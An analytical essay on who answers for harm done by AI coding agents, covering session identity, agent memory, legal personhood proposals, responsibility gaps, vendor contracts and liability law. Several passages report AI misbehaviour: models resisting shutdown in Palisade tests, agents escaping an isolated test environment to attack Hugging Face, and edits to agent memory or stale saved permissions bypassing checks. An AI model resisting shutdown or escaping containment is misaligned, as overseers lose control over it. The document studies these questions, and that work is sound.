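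Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle in which a surgeon transplants each half of a woman's brain into a different body. Both survivors continue her mental life, but they are two people, so they cannot both be her. If every continuation of the October session inherited its blame, every session on that model would be guilty of the deletion, which is hard to believe.

The usual reason for blaming people who forget what they did while drunk does not justify blaming the agent either. IAI's *Memory, Identity, and Responsibility* considers people who know they behave very badly when drunk and never remember it the next day. They are indirectly to blame for the behaviour because they are responsible for getting drunk. In the agent's case, the corresponding earlier decision was a person's choice to let it prepare a change to a production database.

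A more radical challenge comes from Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, who does not require the later self to be the same agent at all. He supposes that each of us becomes a new agent every few seconds. He accepts that your present self would then not be directly to blame for anything an earlier self did. But he argues that it could still be responsible in other ways, because people are often responsible for actions that somebody else performed:

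- Members of a team of assassins share an intention, so each is complicit in the killing, whoever fires the gun.
- Someone who hands over a gun is indirectly responsible for a shooting that they could have foreseen.
- If identical twins with the same character both drive drunk and only one kills a child, the other is equally open to criticism for having the same disposition.
- A president may be liable for an earlier administration's war, in the sense of having a duty to apologise for it, because accepting the office meant accepting that duty.

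Sebo compares a person's successive selves to presidential administrations. An administration lasts four to eight years and can achieve little unless it builds on its predecessors' work, which makes it complicit in many of their policies. A self that lasts four to eight seconds depends even more on the selves before and after it. He thinks this makes us responsible, in at least one of these ways, for most of what we have done.

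His argument refutes the claim that only whoever acted can be responsible, but it applies unevenly to agents. Sessions on the same weights are much like the twins, and a deletion by one is a good reason to distrust the others in similar conditions. Complicity covers fewer sessions. A later session that reads "removed unused column `tax_ref`" and then deletes related code continues the earlier plan, but a session at another company has no part in it.

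Liability hardly carries over to an AI session, because the session has not accepted a position of responsibility and has nothing to make amends with. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the claim that a model "has promised not to do that again" as technically empty, because the next session doesn't remember the mistake and has no commitment to correcting it. The record of past mistakes is in the deployed system, including its training data, safety policies and deployment practices, which people maintain.

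### Reasons, sanctions and moral blame

The argument from non-persistence is strongest on answerability. An agent cannot give its reasons after its session ends, and a later session can only infer them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes answerability as being open to a demand for reasons, with blame only if the answer is inadequate, and it directs the demand at the person who sets the agent's agenda. Reviewers can still ask the developer why the agent got the job and what instructions it had. A good answer may clear the developer but still leave the company not knowing why the agent stopped at one repository.

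When applied to sanctions, the argument holds for punishment that works through the offender's experience of it, but not for prevention. It also leaves out punishment as a public message. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of offenders with severe dementia includes the view that punishment expresses society's disapproval to society at large, so the offender need not understand it. Withdrawing a model after a serious accident could send such a message to customers and competitors, though the company that sells the model would bear the cost.

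The argument is weakest for moral blame, because people blame the dead. If an engineer's careless design fails ten years after her death, reviewers can conclude that she was at fault, even though they cannot question her, penalise her or improve her work. Likewise, the end of a session may mean that blame can no longer affect the agent, but it does not settle whether the agent deserved any.

Whether such an AI can be blamed depends on whether it can deserve blame at all. According to timfduffy, language models meet most or all of the requirements for moral responsibility that he considers important. They weigh reasons and change their answers in response to good ones, and he thinks they have about as much free will as humans do. He has no idea whether they are conscious, which matters on theories on which blame must be deserved. He would still not use moral responsibility to justify rewarding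 or punishing models, and he places legal accountability on the developer, the company running the model or the user.

Keshet (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that a morally responsible agent must have commitments of its own, recognise its actions as its own, and have thoughts that are about things in their own right. Keshet holds that a language model's output, like the words in a book, has meaning only because people give it meaning, and that random sampling among possible outputs is not choice. These objections do not depend on how long a session lasts or what the agent remembers. If Keshet is right, the agent was not to blame for the lost column even while its session was open, and permanent memory alone would not change that.

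## Would memory or a legal identity let an AI answer for its actions?

Lasting memory would be enough to make an agent accountable if the end of a session were the only obstacle. Companies already sell such memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions".

### What coding agents remember now

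According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach a memory store to a session on the Managed Agents service, and the agent can then write text files there for later sessions to read.

In March, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant, though they can turn it off (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Copilot saves facts about a repository, such as coding conventions and dependencies between files, and uses them only in that repository. Before using a fact, it checks it against the current code, which GitHub says prevents it from ever using stale information. A note that nothing reads `tax_ref` would have passed this check, because nothing in the main repository reads it. In January, GitHub (2026) said that its coding, command-line and code-review agents share this memory. A review agent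 could therefore start from the coding agent's mistaken conclusion instead of testing it.

The facts do not last long either. GitHub announced that they would expire after 28 days, and Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* applies that limit to unused facts. In the column example, the tax report fails 88 days after the deployment.

It is also unclear how much a saved lesson changes what an agent does. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) points out that research on agent memory has tested whether an agent can retrieve information, not whether the information affects its later behaviour. An agent might recite the rule "search every repository before dropping a column" and still search only one.

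Memory also brings new risks. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works and finds that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or deleting it. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence, and a saved credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. An agent that carries last month's permission into this month's deployment could bypass a check that an agent without memory would have to pass.

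### What remembering would not fix

Suppose the agent had saved a note in October: "Searched the main repository only, assuming no other code reads this database." The note would help the January review a great deal, because it offers an answer to the question the transcript left open. But the reviewers can read the note themselves. A new session that repeated it to them would add nothing, and would be no better able than they are to tell whether the note gives the real reason.

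The company can also change the note. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session wrote each memory, and tools to restore an earlier version or redact the history. In Copilot, an administrator who deletes a fact about a repository deletes it for everyone. Companies need these tools to correct mistakes, but the tools also let a company under investigation control what its agent remembers. Edits can also affect an agent's behaviour. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents relied less on a user's earlier claim after someone edited the agents' notes about it.

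Copying is a harder problem because several agents can use one Anthropic memory store at the same time. If twenty sessions read the October note, all twenty "remember" removing the column, including any that run on a different model. Locke thought that consciousness of a past action linked a person to it. With shared memory, an agent can have the record of an action that another agent took, so the record does not identify who acted.

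The model may also change between October and January while the notes stay the same. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes a way to decide whether an agent is still the same one. Two states of an agent $A$, at times $t$ and $t'$, have "identity continuity" if

$$D_{KL}(\mathcal{B}(A,t)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(A,t')) < \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(A,t)$ is the agent's probability of giving each possible response to each input at time $t$. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match. Someone has to choose the threshold $\epsilon$. Under this definition, a model upgrade could end the agent's identity even if its memory stayed the same. Two exact copies would have a divergence of zero and count as the same agent, even if only one of them had deleted anything. Menon claims only "functional identity", meaning consistent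 behaviour, values and knowledge, and accepts that nothing has continuous experiences from one model call to the next.

To answer for its actions, even an agent with one fixed model and a private, tamper-proof memory would need something to lose. Deleting the memory, which is irreversible in Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, is the nearest thing to a penalty in these products. But the company using the agent would bear the loss, because the memory holds its conventions and lessons, and the agent's next session would start without them and take on work as readily as before.

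### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein offer a legal remedy for this last problem. They imagine a person who lets an AI improve a slow home internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

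Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity, both of which the investigators lack. Thin identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acted, so that the law can hold responsible whoever was best able to control the AI. Thick identity identifies an AI unit with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty or reward can change its behavior.

They argue that thin identity is necessary but insufficient. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered people, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company often cannot know what an employee intends and cannot watch everyone, whereas the employee can choose not to kill. Similarly, people who use AI agents don't fully know the agents' goals, and checking every decision would cancel the benefit of delegating. Some owners will also be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

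The comparison fits agents roaming the internet better than a production deployment. A company can remove an agent's ability to change a production database, but not an employee's ability to commit murder. It also doesn't need to monitor every decision, because only a small share of an agent's actions are likely to be irreversible. Holding the company liable gives it a reason to control those actions.

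A second example shows why penalties need thick identity. Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. A penalty therefore has to cover whoever shares the same goals, and nobody knows where one set of goals ends and another begins among AIs. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. If that is right, penalizing one copy may do little to deter it.

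### How the algorithmic corporation would work

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would provide thin identity as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp can then hold property, make contracts and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. The law treats anything signed with the key as the A-corp's own act.
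3. The manager gives other AIs tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to inspect settings without changing them, or to spend up to $100. Tokens can expire, and the manager can revoke them.
4. Anyone dealing with one of these AIs checks its signature and permissions against a public registry.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signature from the token to the key, and from the key to the A-corp and its owner. The A-corp pays from its own property and cannot plead that one of its AIs exceeded its authority.

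Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's property. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a court judgment would take some of these away, so the manager has a reason to avoid causing harm and to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. Managers will sometimes choose badly, and other AIs will then waste the A-corp's money until the A-corp can't pay for the computing power to run. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, even if nobody outside knows how many AIs are inside.

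This is an ingenious way to avoid the philosophical question of which AI is which. It also requires only that AIs adjust their plans in response to penalties, not that they be conscious or fear anything. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

But an agent can more easily respond to a penalty described in its prompt than take account of one that arrives months later. The session that removed `tax_ref` had a task it could finish within the hour. Unless its goals included the A-corp's long-term survival, a lawsuit in January would not have affected them. Competition might eventually eliminate A-corps that employ careless agents, but only after those agents cause failures, and a company about to make an irreversible change wants to prevent such a failure.

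The human owner can also undermine the incentives. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who dislikes the AI's goals might take all the assets out as dividends and close the A-corp. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some of the money on their own aims. A company that wants a database updated has little reason to allow that spending.

Even a well-funded A-corp would meet only part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because it could face consequences but couldn't fully explain its actions. Its signatures would show which token authorised the deletion, but not why the agent searched only one repository. To explain the decision, an A-corp would have to send an AI that had read the file, whereas an ordinary corporation can send an employee who remembers the decision.

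### Can the law deter an AI?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the whole approach. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), which summarises an article she wrote with two legal scholars, she answers that we can't. She says a legal person must be able to know the law and act on it, and the law's penalties must dissuade it. She thinks they would not dissuade an AI.

Bryson argues that prison and fines work on people because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Giving software that aversion is harder than programming it to output "Don't put me in jail!" She imagines fitting a robot with a bomb that explodes if the robot is alone for five minutes. The bomb would harm the robot far more than ten minutes of loneliness harms a person, but it would not necessarily motivate the robot to do anything.

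The disagreement is about whether deterrence requires suffering. Bryson compares an AI to a smartphone, whose address book would neither know nor care about a bomb. The comparison no longer fits well, because a current coding agent that learns a command is forbidden or penalized can look for another way to do the task without having to suffer. Arbel and colleagues are right that this is a kind of responsiveness. But the agent treats the penalty as one more fact about its task, so someone has to tell it about the penalty, and the penalty has to interfere with one of its goals.

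Bryson's other argument has held up better. She observes that people set up shell companies to take the blame for them, and that legal personality works for corporations only if the humans in control suffer when the corporation does wrong. If an AI could be a legal person, a business could automate part of its work and limit its liability to what it spent setting up that legal person. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, partly to encourage their use. They reply that courts can already reach an owner's personal assets in cases of fraud or inadequate funding, and that lawmakers could impose unlimited liability if limited liability worked badly. Either remedy would meet Bryson's objection by moving the penalty back to humans, but the A-corp adds less to thin identity as humans bear more of the penalty.

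For a deployment, Bryson's view implies that whoever chose to let the agent act autonomously must bear the penalty and must also control the agent. If a colleague approves the `tax_ref` migration but has no power to limit what the agent may do, recording the colleague's name would not meet this requirement. Bryson also wants companies to document how they build their systems and to log what the systems perceived and decided, as evidence against the humans responsible.

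### Personas and forensic identity

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, are more open to giving AIs legal standing. They argue that if some future AI deserved to be a natural person in law, as humans are, the state could still require a switch to suspend it. But they reject personhood for today's language models, partly because of Locke's forensic test. The same model runs as billions of brief, overlapping instances, each capable of several personas. A persona may keep some characteristics from one instance to the next, but Alexander and Simon conclude that this is not the persistent identity that accountability requires.

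They think some robots might come closer. Their example is a robot that cannot be backed up and whose own hardware holds its long-term memory, does all of its thinking, and does none for any other system. A company would have good reasons not to run its coding agents this way, since one broken machine would end the service. Bryson recommends building commercial AI with backups and replaceable parts wherever people would suffer from losing access to it.

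They defend the off-switch by arguing that suspension is tolerable because a system whose weights and state are saved feels nothing while it is off and loses no future opportunities. If so, suspending an AI as punishment would protect the public but would be a weak deterrent.

None of this rules out A-corps, because a corporation does not need a natural identity. Alexander and Simon note that the state creates a corporation by registering it and can dissolve it. Their position implies that a consistent product name and manner do not make a coding agent deployed today able to promise to be careful next time. Registering a company around the agent could create a defendant, but it would not make the agent able to keep a promise.

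### Putting a human behind each deployment

A-corps need a registry that does not exist yet, but a company can have thin identity now. Arbel and colleagues call for thin identity, as does Bryson. It would still be necessary if thick identity became possible, because an A-corp also needs a human owner.

An account name alone isn't enough to show who made a decision. At Bashi AI, it did not distinguish the technical lead's own approvals from those he had left to agents. A useful record would identify the agent's session separately from the person who started it and show which of them made each decision.

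The tokens in the A-corp proposal would help with this, and they would work without the corporation. A company could give each session its own credential that expires when the task ends and lets the agent write and test a migration but not apply it to production. The PocketOS token, by contrast, gave control of the whole hosting account.

Thin identity is easier to enforce at a company's own approval gate than on the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that anyone can download an open-weight model and modify or run it without the developer's oversight. People can also remove or forge the marks that help trace AI-generated content. A company can avoid relying on such marks by refusing any deployment without a company-issued credential.

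With these records, the January review could quickly identify the developer who started the session and the colleague who approved the change. Whether the developer, the colleague or the company owes the customers anything would still depend on contracts and the law.

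## Which people and companies answer for what an agent does?

Five parties contributed to the loss of the `tax_ref` data: the provider that trained the model, the vendor of the coding tool, the employer that owned the database, the developer who asked for the change, and the colleague who approved it. The provider and the vendor may be one company, as with Claude Code, or two, as when Cursor runs a Claude model. Each party's responsibility should depend largely on what it controlled and what it could foresee, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither prevent nor expect.

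| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, testing and published warnings | That the model sometimes draws firm conclusions from a partial search |
| Tool vendor | The tool's default permissions, standing instructions and logs | That customers would use the agent on databases that matter |
| Employer | Credentials, backups, approval rules, and what it told staff and agents about its systems | That someone would eventually try to remove data still in use |
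| Developer | The wording of the request and the choice to use an agent | That other code might read the column, if they knew about the second repository |
| Colleague who approved | Whether this change went ahead | Little beyond what the pull request displayed |

The employer bears the most responsibility because it owned both repositories and could have required a search of both before anyone dropped a column. The colleague made the final decision on the change but had the least information about it. The model provider can run its model through thousands of test migrations to learn how often the model misses something, but the provider never sees this database.

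Different facts would change the ranking. At PocketOS, a sixth party, the hosting provider, controlled how much the token could do and how soon a deletion took effect, which were the two most important factors.

### The responsibility gap

When a system chooses its own steps, it is hard to judge what people could have foreseen. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would make such foresight impossible. He starts from the traditional rule that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. Under that rule, an operator is responsible for the results when the machine behaves as the manual describes, but not when it does something the manual does not mention, such as exploding, because the operator did not have enough control.

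Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict what it will do, so nobody can write a manual describing how it will behave. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold either of them morally responsible or legally liable. He argues that society must then either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

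The search for `tax_ref` fits his description. No programmer wrote a rule telling the agent to stop at one repository, and the same request might have led to a wider search an hour later.

But Matthias moves too quickly from the claim that nobody could predict the act to the claim that nobody is responsible for the harm. A company only has to foresee the kind of harm to be responsible for taking a precaution, even if it can't foresee how the harm will happen. The owner of an aggressive dog can't say which visitor it will bite, but should still keep the gate shut. Similarly, the employer could not have known which search would fall short, but it could foresee that an agent able to drop columns would one day drop the wrong one. Human engineers make the same mistake, which is one reason companies keep backups. Matthias's argument would be much more convincing if an agent did something that nobody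 in the industry had seen or imagined.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Whether it is a problem depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Philosophers now distinguish a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from a gap in active responsibility, where nobody took on the task of preventing harm. A company can accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. It is much worse to find that nobody was in charge of protecting the customer database, but the company can close that gap by assigning someone to the task.

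Matthias has since attributed the responsibility gap to power as well as technology. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he argued that closing the gap requires confronting the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On this view, the gap exists partly because nobody holds powerful companies accountable, even though it is possible to do so.

### Many hands

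Responsibility could be hard to assign long before AI agents existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. A person does not escape responsibility merely because others contributed too. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the person who caused the harm like the person who objected to it.

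The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports, so no single person's mistake explains the overdoses. Nissenbaum named three other obstacles to accountability in computing: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

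In the column example, the developer may have relied on the colleague to catch mistakes, the colleague on the tests, and whoever wrote the tests on developers knowing which data were in use. Each could honestly claim to have followed the process. Thompson's method would still produce separate questions. The developer can explain what the request left out, the colleague what they looked at, and an engineering manager why a passing test was enough to drop a column.

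An agent makes it harder to assign responsibility because it does work that one of the people involved would otherwise have done and, after its session ends, cannot tell reviewers why it stopped searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that a more complex system makes responsibility harder to assign.

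Organisations create much of this difficulty and can remove much of it in advance. Suppose the company had a standing rule that the owner of the customer database must confirm, before any column is dropped, that no other system uses it. The January reviewers would then know whom to ask. The rule would not require anybody to predict the agent's behaviour, and it would work equally well for a change that a person wrote. The owner might still forget to check the reporting repository and miss the tax report, but that omission would give the reviewers a better starting point than five people who each thought the check was somebody else's job.

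Whoever has this duty also needs the means to carry it out. A database owner who can't search the other repositories can't give a reliable confirmation, and would mainly serve as someone to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that the operator had limited power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the reputation of whoever built it.

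Her cases come from older forms of automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The operators made mistakes, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information, and blaming only the operators would leave that problem unfixed.

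Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish expects that somebody will be blamed, but often the wrong person, or the right person too much. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, which is closer to Elish's prediction.

Farrag and Saber found a similar pattern in the documentation for coding agents. GitHub lists its Copilot agent as the author of a change and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while its terms make the user responsible for the result. How much control the nearest person has depends more on the product's settings than on that person's attention or skill. But the documents can't prove that individuals take the blame, because the "user" in such a contract is normally a company.

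The approval of the `tax_ref` change illustrates the risk. The colleague who approved it could have asked whether anything outside the repository read the column, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to ask. An incident report that concludes "the reviewer approved a destructive change" would be true, but the next reviewer would still work from a screen with the same information missing.

### Who the vendors' contracts make responsible

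*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools and found that providers typically give users the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for its correctness and consequences. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers some business customers protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

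Treude mainly criticizes the contracts for treating delegating a task to an agent the same as using a tool. The user carries the same responsibility whether they accepted one suggested line or let the agent work alone for an afternoon. He thinks this made sense when a person closely supervised the software. For agents, he proposes separate responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change, and merging or deploying it.

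Farrag and Saber took up that proposal by comparing the contracts with the products. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including eighteen policy documents from seven providers. The rest describe four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the controls that GitHub itself applies to changes. They divided the work into nine events:

- assigning the task
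- producing and approving a plan
- writing the change
- opening the pull request
- running checks
- reviewing
- approving
- merging
- deploying

For each event they recorded five dimensions of accountability: authority to act, execution, verification, consequences and the record left behind.

A company cannot tell from its contract whether its duty to check falls at review, at merge or before deployment. Farrag and Saber searched all eighteen policy documents for words naming the nine events. Five events did not appear at all. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, but always in another sense, such as the "assignment" of a contract.

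#### A duty with no record

Farrag and Saber found no documented record that a user had carried out the check that most contracts require. The evidence that does remain can mislead, because a reviewer can click "approve" without reading. A reviewer can also read every line but leave no evidence of it by merging without submitting a review, which GitHub permits unless the company requires approvals.

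GitHub's audit log, the organisation-wide history of who did what, records that someone submitted a review but not whether it was an approval or a comment, and GitHub keeps the entries for 180 days. Each pull request also has its own review history, which let Manji count the approvals at Bashi AI. Farrag and Saber therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody could use the published record to establish who endorsed a change seven months after a merge. They are right that nobody could establish why, since neither history contains the reviewer's reasons unless the reviewer wrote them down.

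Cursor is the clearest example of a mismatch between a company's contract and its product. Its terms make the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions, but it also sells a feature that evaluates a pull request, rates its risk, and approves it if the risk is low enough. Farrag and Saber accept that this may not be a legal contradiction, because a customer can remain responsible for a task it has delegated. But the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgement, so it cannot show whether the customer evaluated anything.

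GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output before using it, but the three documents it publishes for customers with volume licences, who probably run agents on the largest scale, contain no express duty to do so. Those customers may still have such a duty under general law or under documents that Farrag and Saber did not collect.

#### Three positions on merging

The vendors also disagree about whether a person has to be involved when a change joins the main code:

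- **A person must act.** Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. In Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, the tool blocks the merge of any pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries it with a manual approval. Outside that mode, Claude Code's documentation only advises people to review changes first.
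- **An agent may approve.** Cursor's agent can approve changes below a risk threshold that a person has set in advance. It refuses anything above the threshold, and anything in which an automated reviewer has found a problem that needs human attention.
- **The vendor advises a check.** Devin's documentation recommends human review before a merge but does not enforce it. Devin does require explicit approval for each deployment made through its own hosting feature.

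These positions are already changing. On 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's review agent approve pull requests, though the option is off by default. GitHub also documents how a user can tell a Copilot session to merge a pull request as soon as the platform's rules permit. A company that assumes GitHub will always involve a person in every merge may therefore be relying on a setting that one of its administrators has changed.

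Farrag and Saber identified fifteen mechanisms that hold work back until someone or something performs a check. The vendors describe thirteen of these as controls that a customer can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass. The employer's choice of settings largely determines whether an approver can stop a change.

The study has real weaknesses because it covers documentation rather than what teams do, and because claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong. Other readers checked eight such claims and refuted five. Farrag and Saber acknowledge that readers should weigh their finding about missing evidence with this record in mind, although a further reading of the relevant pages supported the finding. Their account of merging is more secure, because an independent coder agreed with them in 23 of 25 decisions about whether mechanisms force a check and who performs it.

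### When a company says the AI did it

Contracts divide losses between the parties that signed them. The customers whose tax references disappeared never agreed to the model provider's terms, so their claims depend on the law and on their own contracts with the company.

A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said Air Canada was suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, and ordered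 the airline to pay $812.02 in total.

The case is a weak precedent. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also concerned wrong information from a chatbot rather than an action by an agent. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not hold that a company is automatically liable for everything its AI does, so a company that did take reasonable care might not be liable.

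California has put the same idea into law with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The California bill is narrow because it removes one defense and creates no new liability. A defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or company shares the fault. The claimant still needs a legal basis for the claim. One example, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, is the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

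The law therefore rules out the most direct argument for Matthias's gap but allows a less direct one. The company that lost the tax references could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the search on its own. It could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the error, though that would be difficult because deleting a column that another program uses is an ordinary error. It could also argue that the tool vendor was partly at fault. It could not currently assign a share of the fault to the agent, because the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and proposals to give AIs legal standing have not become law.

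### California's case against OpenAI

A much larger dispute may test how much companies are expected to foresee. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents were running on experimental models in a cybersecurity test and had escaped an environment meant to isolate them.

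In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says that the models "do not behave predictably" and also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both statements can be true if foreseeability concerns the kind of harm. OpenAI could not have predicted which agent would attack which server, but the state alleges that the company knew the models could be destructive, had removed safeguards for testing, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state is not asking the court to decide what the agents intended.

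The lawsuit is based on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the business-practices law. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

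OpenAI has not publicly blamed the agents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. His reply could help OpenAI show that it responded responsibly after July. It may be less useful for arguing that the danger was unforeseeable, because he said every major lab had identified it.

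Four advocacy groups make similar claims about the wider industry in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). It names companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX corporate groups as defendants. Neither case names an individual engineer as a defendant, but California's complaint lists "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

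Both suits are still at the allegation stage. The OpenAI case is simpler in one respect than most production accidents, because OpenAI filled most of the roles in the table. It trained the models, built the test environment, chose the tasks and was responsible for monitoring them. In the column example, a court would have to divide those roles among several companies.

### European rules on products and oversight

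The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude that liability. If a manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives vendors a reason to keep good logs.

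The directive would do little to help the company in the example, because only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as a company's customer database. An individual who lost private photographs because of a defective storage app would have a better case, and the app's developer could be liable even if a coding agent wrote the faulty code.

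The EU's AI Act deals with oversight rather than compensation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to a legal description of a named approver, and it makes the organisation responsible for ensuring that person is capable.

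Neither article automatically applies to a coding agent. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and credit decisions about individuals, but not writing software. An agent could still fall under the rules if a company used it for another purpose, such as a safety component in running an electricity network. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. For most companies that deploy ordinary business software, Article 26 is therefore a useful model for choosing an approver but not a legal requirement.

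### What an approver personally risks

An approver can be accountable to an employer without being liable to anyone else. Inside the company, the approver has to explain to a manager or an incident review what they checked and why they accepted the change, and can be asked to do so even if nobody outside the company suffered a loss. The consequences might include extra training, the loss of approval rights or, in a serious case, dismissal. A court considers the narrower question of whether someone broke a legal duty and must pay for the harm.

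The company usually has to pay. Its customers have contracts with the company, not with the employee who clicked "approve". If they claim negligence, common-law systems generally make an employer liable for what its employees do wrong in the course of their work. Customers may also be able to sue the employee, but the employer is more likely to have the money or insurance. California's Labor Code also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

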